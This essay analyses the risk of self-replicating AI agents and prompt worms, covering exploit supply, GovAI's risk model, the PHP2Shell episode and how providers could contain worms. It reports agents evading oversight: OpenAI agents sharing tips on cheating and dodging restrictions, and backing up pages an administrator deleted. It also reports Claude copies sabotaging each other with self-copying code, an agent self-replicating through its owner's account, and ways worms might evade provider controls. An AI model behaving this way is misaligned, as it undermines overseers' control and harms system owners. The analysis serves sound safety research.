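As of early December 2026, there seems to be no public record of a prompt worm spreading outside a laboratory. An outbreak could have gone unnoticed or unreported, because an infected agent may appear to work normally.

Some components of a worm that spreads between AI applications are already public. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites a study that found 157 malicious agent skills among 98,380 on two public registries, or about one in 630. These skills stole data or hijacked agents, but the study did not show that any spread by themselves. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) describes AgentHopper, a demonstration worm that spread between AI coding assistants through shared code.

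Finding the right wording may not need a skilled person either. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-Red, its internal system for finding attacks, had discovered self-copying texts in simulations, where agents copied them into their own emails and files (Cross, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*). OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulations and plans to train future models not to reproduce such texts.

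The closest real case occurred on DseWiki, a small German website for programmers that anyone could edit. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters report, reports that OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits there. From May 2026, the agents used the site to exchange tips on cheating at their tasks and avoiding OpenAI's restrictions. When an administrator began deleting the pages in alphabetical order, agents made backups, and one left directions to a page whose name began with "ZZZ".

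The agents exchanged instructions on a public website for weeks. This was not a prompt worm, because the account describes no text that made its readers copy it, but a prompt worm could travel through the same kind of channel.

### Agents that copy only their instructions

A whole agent can also copy itself without copying the model it runs on. *Personality Self-Replicators*, an online post from 2026, notes that one OpenClaw agent differs from another only in about 50 kilobytes of text files, which hold its instructions and memory. The rest is free software and a rented model. The agent can set up a server, install OpenClaw, copy its files across and start a second agent. The model that Air and colleagues' agents copied was 119 gigabytes, more than two million times larger than these files. RepliBench, AISI's set of replication tests, already included this kind of copying in 2025.

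Such an agent needs a server and a way to pay for the model, but it doesn't need to break into a computer or trick another application. In the post's example, an agent uses its owner's cloud account to copy itself while she sleeps. Some companies offer small servers for free, and an agent might have access to its owner's credit card. It could also earn money, as in METR's rogue replication scenario.

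According to the post, the harm would be similar to that of computer viruses, mainly fraud, spam and wasted computing power. The post rates this as much less dangerous than a powerful model escaping with its weights, but likely to happen sooner. Another risk raised in the post is that copies could evolve. An agent can edit its own files, and any edits that help it spread would become more common. That would happen only if enough of the altered copies still worked, which nobody has measured.

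### Whether providers could cut them off

An agent that runs on a rented model sends every request through the model's provider. The provider could look for the same suspicious text in many customers' requests, refuse those requests and suspend the accounts. This would protect every application that used the provider's models, without their owners installing anything. WannaCry's kill switch had a similar effect, but only by luck. Server companies could also shut down an agent's machines, and payment companies could block its transactions.

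This control is strongest while only a few companies have models good enough to run an agent for long periods. The main risk raised in the post is that an agent could switch to another provider, or split its requests so that none looked suspicious. DeepSeek-V3.2, which AgentWorm infected in 78% of trials, is an open-weight model, so many companies can offer it.

The provider also has to notice in time. If each round in the *AgentWorm* projection took half an hour (an invented figure), the worm would reach nearly all 40,000 agents in about four hours. Detection may have taken much longer in the DseWiki case. 极客公园 reports that OpenAI had known about the edits for a few weeks by early September. If OpenAI did not know earlier, its agents had been using the site for at least two months before it found out.

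Blocking a prompt worm would contain it without removing it, as the Conficker Working Group did with Conficker. The text would stay in the agents' files and could start spreading again if their owners switched to another provider. But the provider that blocked it would have contact details for many of these owners, whereas the people fighting Conficker had to rely on internet providers to pass on warnings.

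No provider can cut off the worm that Guan and colleagues built, so someone would have to clean or disconnect each infected machine, including any that nobody looks after. An agent that lost access to its rented model could switch to a downloaded one, but it would then have to find hardware to run that model.

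## What AI does to the supply of exploits and the speed of repair

Someone could also use a language model to write a conventional worm like WannaCry, which would then need no model to spread. In their work for GovAI, Halstead and Righetti argue that people who would release such a worm mainly lack an "elite exploit". They use this term for an exploit that lets an outsider run any code on a machine with at least administrator privileges, needs no action by the user, and works on more than ten million systems.

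Software makers can use the same AI to find flaws and patch them first. The effect on worms therefore depends on how much AI adds to the supply of exploits and how quickly people repair the flaws.

### Why elite exploits are scarce

The best evidence comes from the Shadow Brokers' leak in April 2017. WannaCry and NotPetya followed within 11 weeks, and no other worm since 2009 has done damage on that scale. Work on both had started before the leak. In February 2017 security researchers found an early version of WannaCry that couldn't spread itself. A third worm, EternalRocks, appeared a month after the leak and used seven of the leaked NSA tools, but it had no destructive payload and its author soon shut it down.

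NotPetya is weaker evidence than WannaCry, because it might have done much of its damage using stolen passwords, without the NSA's exploits. The npm worms needed no such exploit. Halstead and Righetti accept that there may be other ways to make a very damaging worm, such as combining several weaker exploits.

High prices also suggest that elite exploits are scarce. Brokers who resell them to governments pay $1 million to $7 million each. Lone hackers are so numerous that prices would collapse if they could make these exploits. Instead, one broker's top offer rose from $3 million in 2019 to at least $7 million. Part of the rise may reflect demand, since there is now more to steal online. The Shadow Brokers' auction attracted bids of only about $1,000, but bidders could not tell what they would get and would lose their money if someone outbid them.

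The NSA reportedly spent nearly a year finding the Windows flaw and writing EternalBlue. Nobody outside the agency knows how many people worked on it, so Halstead and Righetti assume one to five, which gives a cost of roughly $180,000 to $910,000. They guess that the rest of WannaCry would have taken one person 3 to 25 months. On their middle guesses, the exploit took about three times as much work as everything else, and the NSA's staff were probably more skilled than the people who wrote the rest.

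An elite exploit is probably harder to make today. EternalBlue was a single exploit, whereas an attacker would now need a chain of three or four to get the same control. Halstead and Righetti used an AI model to search Google's database of zero-days that attackers have used. The search found about four elite exploits from 2020 to 2024 and about five in 2025. The United States and its allies, spyware companies and one prize-winning hacker made them. The search could not count exploits that nobody has caught.

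### GovAI's risk model

Halstead and Righetti divide attackers into five classes, from hobbyists to the most capable states. For each class they estimate the chance that its members could build a data-damaging worm within a year, and the chance that at least one of them would release it if they could. Multiplying these gives p, the chance of an attack from that class. The chance of at least one attack from any class is

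1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

Multiplying this by the damage a worm would do gives the expected damage for the year.

The table shows the survey's median estimates of what different attackers could do in 12 months without better AI. The estimates in the last two columns are for attackers who already have an elite exploit.

| Attacker | Could make the exploit: experts | Could make the exploit: forecasters | Could build the rest: experts | Could build the rest: forecasters |
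|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lone professional hacker | 0% | 0.5% | 0% | 7% |
| Team of 10 experienced hackers | 1% | 25% | 5% | 50% |
| State team of 100 | 27% | 70% | 55% | 95% |
| State team of 1,000 | 94% | 95% | 98% | 99% |

Halstead and Righetti give a country like North Korea a 33% chance of being able to make an elite exploit and are almost certain it could do the rest. They put the chance that a country in this class would release the worm at 2% to 5%. Multiplying 33% by the middle of that range, 3.5%, gives a p of about 1.2%. The same method gives about 2.9% for the most capable states, and the other classes add very little, so the total is about 4% a year. The actual rate since 2009 has been about three times as high, perhaps because the calculation does not allow for another leak like the one in 2017.

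A weakness of the model is that it treats everyone in a class as equally able. The survey put the number of lone professional hackers at 10,000 to 100,000. If AI let a quarter of them make elite exploits, that would be 2,500 to 25,000 people. If 8% of those people (Halstead and Righetti's estimate for this class) could also build the rest of a worm, 200 to 2,000 people could release one. Even if nearly all of them were unwilling, one might do it. Halstead and Righetti say they might have done better to include the number of attackers separately.

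However, their estimate of the added risk assumes that defenders gain nothing from the same AI. It also leaves out adaptive worms like the one Guan and colleagues built.

### What experts and forecasters expected

Halstead and Righetti ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight cybersecurity experts and 13 people with strong forecasting records answered in the summer of 2025. Four experts and 13 forecasters answered a second round that winter. The survey used experts who were easy to reach, so they may not be typical of their field.

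Respondents considered a scenario in which a study finds that AI lets a quarter of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone, make elite exploits in three months. In the scenario, anyone can download the AI model, and it never refuses a request. Given this scenario, the median expert put the chance of a worm doing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 at 41%, 3.5 times the estimate without it. The median forecaster said 15%, three times the estimate without it.

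These answers imply starting points of about 12% and 5%. Only one worm since 2009, NotPetya, has done about $10 billion of damage. That is a rate of about 6% a year, which is closer to the forecasters' 5%.

The risk model implies that the scenario would add roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to the expected damage from a first worm. When respondents estimated the yearly damage from all such worms directly, the scenario raised the median expert's figure from $15 billion to $67 billion and the median forecaster's from $10 billion to $33 billion. Halstead and Righetti find the starting figures implausible because the average since 2009 has been around $1 billion a year. The relative increase is more useful than the totals, though it is still a judgement by about 20 people.

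Some experts gave a country like North Korea a 1% to 5% chance of being able to make an elite exploit, while several others gave it more than 50%.

The results of the two rounds are also hard to reconcile. In the second round, the median expert thought a lone professional who already had an elite exploit had almost no chance of building the rest of the worm. If that is right, an AI that supplied only the exploit would add little risk from lone hackers. One explanation is that a model able to write elite exploits could probably help write the rest of the worm too. Some respondents also thought the scenario would mean that criminal groups and states had become more capable.

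### Safeguards and a head start for defenders

The survey also asked about two alternatives to letting everyone download the model. In one, the company keeps the weights private and trains the model to refuse requests for exploits. In the other, four large software companies and three vetted bug-hunting organisations get an unrestricted version four months before everyone else.

The median expert and the median forecaster both thought either policy would reduce the risk of a $10 billion worm, but respondents disagreed about how much. They generally expected safeguards to stop mainly less skilled hackers, since a more capable group could get around a model's refusals or steal its weights. Several doubted that four months was long enough to patch so much software.

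Anthropic has since tried combining the two policies. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to roughly 150 vetted organisations that defend software. It later released Fable, a version with strong safeguards, to the public. Because Anthropic has not released the weights, the defenders' head start lasts until someone else offers an equally capable model without restrictions. AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for downloadable models, so this head start may not be much longer than the one respondents doubted.

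### How quickly models learned to write exploits

Until early 2026, AI models were much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Claude Opus 4.6 found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. But when Anthropic asked it to exploit flaws it had found in the Firefox browser, several hundred attempts produced only two working exploits. Both worked only in a test version of Firefox with some protections removed. On the same flaws, Mythos produced 181 working exploits.

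Mythos could also work backwards from a patch to an exploit. Anthropic tested it on 21 newly disclosed flaws in the core of Windows, and it wrote demonstration exploits for 18 of them, the first within 31 minutes of the patch becoming available. People have usually needed days or weeks to turn a patch into an exploit.

None of these exploits met every part of GovAI's definition. The closest gave an outsider full control of FreeBSD machines with no action by the user, but too few machines run FreeBSD for it to qualify. On Windows, Mythos found eight ways for a program already on a machine to gain full control, but a worm would still need a way onto the machine. These results also came from expert teams with very large computing budgets, whereas the survey's scenario concerns moderately skilled people working alone.

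Even so, Halstead and Righetti cannot rule out that a downloadable model as capable as Mythos, with no safeguards, would make the scenario real. The median expert had expected this in 2031 or 2032 and the median forecaster in 2029 or 2030 (the study gives both dates for each group). Halstead and Righetti now think these dates look too late. The takeover of AISI's hardest test network by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra strengthens that view, although breaking into one company's network does not require an exploit that works on ten million systems.

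Mythos has also helped defenders. It found thousands of unknown flaws across every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system. But somebody still has to fix each flaw, and the owners of the affected machines have to install the patch.

### The PHP emergency

About 70% of websites run on PHP, a programming language. On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation, which maintains it, released emergency patches for two flaws known together as PHP2Shell. The flaws let an outsider run code on a web server without logging in.

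*PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers found several PHP bugs in 2024 that were more than a decade old, but nobody fixed them because they did not seem exploitable. In 2026 a team at Calif used AI to build working exploits for them. Other software makers have probably set aside old bugs for the same reason, and AI could make some of those dangerous too. Checking them will take time that small projects may not have. The PHP Foundation now gets more bug reports but has about as many contributors as before.

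Calif told the foundation about the flaws months in advance, and the largest web hosts received patches before the public did, but information about the flaws still leaked. Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) describes a request that reached the company's decoy servers about 16 hours before the patch came out.

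The announcement set off mass patching around the world, according to *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner 2026). *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* (Kovacs 2026) reported that operators of a botnet based on Mirai were trying to exploit the flaws within two days. The internet company Cloudflare counted millions of attempts, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said that none had worked, according to *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* (Constantin 2026). Some of the disruption came from precautions, such as Japanese banks going offline.

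By 26 October there was still no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One researcher had recorded 35 successful break-ins, but only on unpatched decoy servers he had set up as easy targets. Unit 42 withdrew a statement linking the flaws to an attack on a European government agency.

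Later accounts conflict about the damage. On 4 November, Ferreira (2026) wrote in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that the exploit "ravages servers". A month later, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. That question would be strange after a wave of mass break-ins, so Ferreira's phrase is probably an exaggeration, though quieter break-ins may have gone unnoticed.

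Whittaker credits the head start given to large hosts, and also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. An exploit that works on one server may fail on another with different settings. But according to an expert quoted by SC Media UK, the security company Trail of Bits built a reliable exploit that worked on standard servers with their usual protections and gave full control of the machine. If that description is accurate, it seems to meet GovAI's definition of an elite exploit, and it existed within days of the patch. Websites were safer partly because Trail of Bits kept it private.

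It is also too early to rule out a worm, because WannaCry appeared 59 days after Microsoft's patch and NotPetya 105 days after it. The 59th day after the PHP patch is 19 December 2026. Whittaker warned at the end of October that millions of websites and servers still lacked the patch. By then there was another flaw that could let attackers run code, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported that it would not get an emergency patch.

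### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

AI helps attackers write exploits and defenders write patches. It does less to speed up installation, because that depends on the owners of the machines. Between 2008 and 2014, half of users took about 100 days to install a patch. People have become faster since then, at least in emergencies. In 2021, while attackers were exploiting flaws in Microsoft Exchange email servers, owners patched more than 92% of the servers within 23 days. Halstead and Righetti think 90% of users of popular software now install a patch within two weeks to three months.

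Suppose ten million machines have a flaw and their owners patch 90% of them in 30 days, fixing the same percentage of the remaining machines each day. A worm that takes 30 days to build would find one million vulnerable machines. A worm that takes two days would find about 8.6 million and, by the growth equation, would spread 8.6 times as fast. If owners patched 90% in a week instead, the two-day worm would still find about 5.2 million. Giving the largest hosts a patch early, as the PHP Foundation did, helps more because they can install it before attackers can study it.

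Defenders have an advantage over longer periods, because they can use AI to check software before they release it. Halstead and Righetti expect this to start helping after about 6 to 12 months, as new versions replace old ones. The benefit will be larger if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, since defenders who search first can fix them before attackers find them. Using different models and prompts could reduce this overlap.

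Attackers will therefore probably gain more than defenders in the first few months after a large improvement in AI, and defenders will probably gain more after about a year, at least in software that someone maintains. But only seven months separated Mythos from GPT-6.2 Astra. If improvements keep coming that quickly, attackers could get a new advantage before defenders have caught up with the last one. Better-checked software also doesn't protect a TV box or a hospital scanner that nobody updates.

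## Whether a program's weakness limits the harm it can do

People draw two opposite lessons about weak AI systems from worms, and each depends on an assumption that the history of worms does not establish. Some conclude that a weak AI system could do enormous harm, because worms did. Others conclude that weak AI systems are safe to learn from, because the world recovered from every worm.

### The argument that weak programs can do great harm

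1. Worms had almost no ability of their own.
2. Worms did billions of dollars of damage.
3. So a program's lack of ability does not limit the harm it can do.

The claim about damage is safe if it rests on WannaCry and NotPetya. The costs of earlier worms are too uncertain to help.

The claim about ability is true only in the sense that a program like NotPetya could not reason or learn. NotPetya could break into an unpatched Windows computer about as well as the NSA could, because it used the NSA's code. Its makers also used an existing password-stealing tool and distributed the worm through M.E.Doc's updates, which customers trusted. ILOVEYOU needed no exploit, but it depended on the design of Outlook and on people's willingness to open a message from someone they knew. WannaCry shows how much the borrowed code mattered, since a February 2017 version that could not spread by itself caused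 no outbreak.

Ability does seem to limit harm, but the limit seems to apply to the whole combination of program, exploit, network and users. This is only partly reassuring, because a company can test what its AI model can do but not everything that other people might later connect it to. Nobody could have predicted the WannaCry outbreak by studying the program's February version. An exploit that takes experts months to write can be copied in seconds, so it can pass overnight from some of the world's most skilled hackers to much less skilled ones.

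AI agents can also gain abilities from each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes an attack by a group of OpenAI's agents, some of which used exploits that other agents had shared on a message board. Testing one agent alone would not have revealed this.

Working together does not always help so much. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which 45 agents looked for flaws in 15 open-source projects and discussed their work on a forum. Using Claude Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, about ten per million tokens. Agents working separately found 21, about three per million. But roughly half of the flaws the group found were in code the separate agents had not been told to search. On the parts that both searched, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable.

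The argument also goes too far when applied to AI. Worms show that a program can do great harm with little ability of its own, but not that more ability makes no difference. A language model can work out for itself how to break into a machine, and Luo and colleagues found that models with more general ability broke into more servers.

### The argument that weak programs are safe to learn from

1. No worm has caused a loss that the world could not recover from.
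2. Weak AI systems that copy themselves will do similar kinds of harm.
3. So it is safe to let weak AI systems fail and learn from the results.

The claim about recovery is true of countries and large companies, though not of everyone who lost their only copy of a photo to ILOVEYOU. Luck explains some of the limits on the damage, such as WannaCry's kill switch, but not all of them. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of WannaCry and NotPetya would have cost around $100 billion. The world would have recovered from that as well, since it is ten times the cost of NotPetya but only about 0.1% of the world's output in 2017.

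Another objection is that there have been too few worms to say much about rare disasters. Johansmeyer's list has 17 major ones. If each had had a 16% chance of causing an unrecoverable loss, there would still have been about a 5% chance of getting through all 17 without one:

0.84^17 ≈ 0.05

Only four of the 17 worms damaged data, and for those four the same calculation allows a chance as high as 53% each. Nobody thinks the real chance was near that high, but that confidence comes from what people know about backups and repairs, not from the number of worms they have survived.

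The record can also change suddenly. At the end of 2016, there was no reliable estimate of $1 billion or more in damage from any worm. Six months later, NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage.

The assumption that weak AI systems resemble worms is harder to justify, because defenders would learn less from a captured copy of an adaptive worm than they did from a copy of the Morris worm.

People can learn from a recoverable failure only if they notice it. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and disclosed three security incidents on 30 July 2026. The search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. By then, the finished model had been out for about six months. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481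 million transcripts.

People took years to learn from the early worms. Email worms were still spreading widely in 2004, five years after Melissa. AI systems may change too quickly for people to learn in time.

*Personality Self-Replicators* suggests, more hopefully, that agents which copy only their text files could serve as a rehearsal for larger threats. One reader added that clumsy early agents might use up the easiest money from scams, leaving less for more capable ones. Another thought it might be better not to have good defences at first, so that the public would become suitably alarmed. A third replied that a warning would lose its value if people found out that someone had chosen not to prevent the damage. That reply seems right, and deliberately leaving people exposed would also harm them.

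### Three things that determine the damage

A rough way to see where ability matters is to split the harm into three factors:

harm = hosts infected × harm per host per day × days to recovery

Maersk reinstalled about 49,000 computers in ten days and lost $250 million to $300 million, which is between $500 and $600 per computer per day. If the work had taken six months, which Maersk's chairman considered normal, the same daily cost would have added up to around $5 billion. The total would probably have been lower, since staff would have found ways to work without the missing systems.

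By contrast, Conficker infected millions of computers and stayed for years, but it did almost no harm per computer per day.

| Factor | What determined it for past worms | What a more capable program could do |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts infected | Shared flaws, reused passwords and network connections | Find a different way into each machine |
| Harm per host per day | What people used the machine for, and whether the worm's author chose to destroy data | Pick out the most important machines |
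| Days to recovery | Backups, spare equipment and skilled staff | Delete backups, hide, and reinfect cleaned machines |

The intelligence of past worms contributed almost nothing to any of these factors. A good exploit let a worm infect more hosts, but the worm did not have to understand the exploit. Erasing a disk takes little skill. NotPetya made Maersk's recovery much harder by wiping its domain controllers, but it did not have to single them out, because it was wiping most of the company's other computers too.

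A language model could affect all three, but the experiments so far mainly concern the number of hosts. Guan and colleagues measured how far their worm spread, but nobody was trying to remove it, so we can learn little about recovery from their results. This gap is important because we need evidence about recovery to judge whether a loss would be unrecoverable.

The formula is only a guide, since the factors affect one another. If a worm infects every company in an industry at once, there may not be enough skilled people to repair the machines, and recovery will take longer everywhere.

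### Harm that nobody intended

Several worms did damage that their makers did not intend. Shoch and Hupp wanted to borrow idle computers, and Morris wanted his worm to go unnoticed. NotPetya's makers meant to do harm, but much of the cost fell on companies outside the country they were attacking. In each case, the unintended damage came from many copies acting at once or from connections between machines, so running one copy on one computer would not have revealed it.

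AI agents can cause trouble in the same way. In another of Anthropic's experiments, the researchers gave three copies of the same Claude model one program running on a shared machine, and told each copy to translate it into a different programming language. At first, none of the copies knew about the others. Each test lasted four hours, and the researchers repeated it 120 times for each model.

All the tested models soon assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts and wrote self-copying programs to sabotage each other's work. Some disguised their programs as another agent's. Nobody had asked the agents to do any of this. Each had an ordinary programming job, and they came into conflict because the jobs could not all succeed.

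The weaker models were worse at ending the conflict. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, often with apologies and a request for a human to decide. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs either ended with one agent shutting the others out or did not end. Anthropic attributes this to the fact that those models repeatedly failed to consider what the other agents were trying to do. Their lack of ability made the trouble last longer, as it did with the broken worm at Xerox PARC.

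The more capable agents were not simply safer, though. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action more quickly.

At least some of the agents in the experiment had full administrator rights on the shared machine, and the researchers had built the conflict into the instructions, though they based the design on behaviour they had seen in real use. The experiment is good evidence that agents can write self-copying programs without being told to, but it does not show how often this would happen in an ordinary workplace.

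Agents can also overload a system without attacking anyone. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, the agents set up programs that checked it 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Slammer's copies caused a similar problem by filling the network links they all needed.

Using many copies of one model makes this more likely, because the copies tend to make the same choices. In an early version of another test, 18 of 30 agents working on a game independently chose the same name for their part of the project. If one agent makes a mistake, most of the others may therefore make it too. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and run on different models.

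### How dangerous self-copying agents would be

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that AI could take over "the entire internet" with a persistent botnet within a year, according to Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026). Jeffrey Ladish, the director of Palisade Research, had warned in May that the world was quickly nearing a point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI, because it could copy itself to thousands of computers, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*.

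Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, also thinks a worm with no central service to switch off might be hard to contain. Euronews (2026) reports the related worry that turning off a single machine would achieve little once the AI was running on others, as has been true of every worm since 1988.

Others think these warnings go too far. Jamieson O'Reilly, a specialist in offensive security, compared many of the test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's work on cheap devices. His suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic sells AI and frightening results also make AI look capable. But AISI, which has no product to sell, has also found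 that AI models can take over a simulated company network. Nobody was defending that network, so the result does not show that the models could beat a well-defended one.

Jessica Ji of Georgetown University told Reuters that the likelihood of AI models spreading by themselves was "not zero, but nor is it guaranteed". One expert told Live Science that people who use AI for attacks are a more immediate worry than AI systems "roaming the internet".

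A self-copying agent could be impossible to eliminate but only a nuisance. Conficker and Emotet were both close to this. *Personality Self-Replicators* notes that police from eight countries disrupted the Emotet malware in 2021 and that it was spreading again within a year. The more important disagreement is whether a surviving agent would become more dangerous over time.

In a 2024 debate on the forum LessWrong, some argued that agents able to copy themselves and adapt would be a point of no return, because copies that hid well or resisted removal would survive and multiply, and a single survivor could restart the spread. Their opponents replied that such agents would spend their time avoiding detection and have far less computing power than AI companies, so they would fall further behind the best models. If they grew rich enough to buy a lot of computing power, they would also attract the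 police. The opponents saw a bigger danger in models that companies trust with sensitive work, because those models already have the access that a rogue agent would have to steal.

The argument about falling behind assumes that the agents must improve themselves. They could instead download better open-weight models as people released them. If the lag AISI measured holds, they would stay four to seven months behind the best private models. Defenders with the newest models would still have an advantage, but it would not protect machines that nobody was defending.

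*Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a 2026 LessWrong post, revived the debate after Guan and colleagues published their experiment. One reader suggested that rogue agents could also leave instructions on public websites to hijack ordinary agents that read them. Cleaning the infected machines would not remove those instructions from the web.

Sceptics answered mainly with economic arguments. Processors that can run strong models are valuable, so their owners have good reason to notice theft and reset them. *The Agentic Clusterfuck* adds that an independent agent could not earn enough to survive, because an established company can always start another AI worker for less than the agent must spend on itself. If the agent turned to crime, criminal groups could undercut it in the same way. But the same post calls AI worms "basically bound to happen".

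These two claims are compatible. An agent that pays for its computing power has to compete with companies, but a worm that steals computing power does not. The worm also does not need to match the best models at everything, as long as it can get into devices, hide and copy itself. The economic argument is therefore much stronger against METR's rogue replication scenario than against a worm on neglected devices.

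The harm such a worm did would depend largely on what those devices were for. A botnet of TV boxes could flood websites with traffic, which is usually just a nuisance. Infecting a neglected hospital computer could do more harm, because it might be running a scanner.

Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, suggests that people may need to release their own AI agents onto the internet to fight such worms, like white blood cells. This could help on machines whose owners never clean them, but the defending agents would be fighting other agents for control of the same computers, much as the Claude agents did in Anthropic's experiment. The defenders would need strict limits on what they could change, and people would need a reliable way to stop them.
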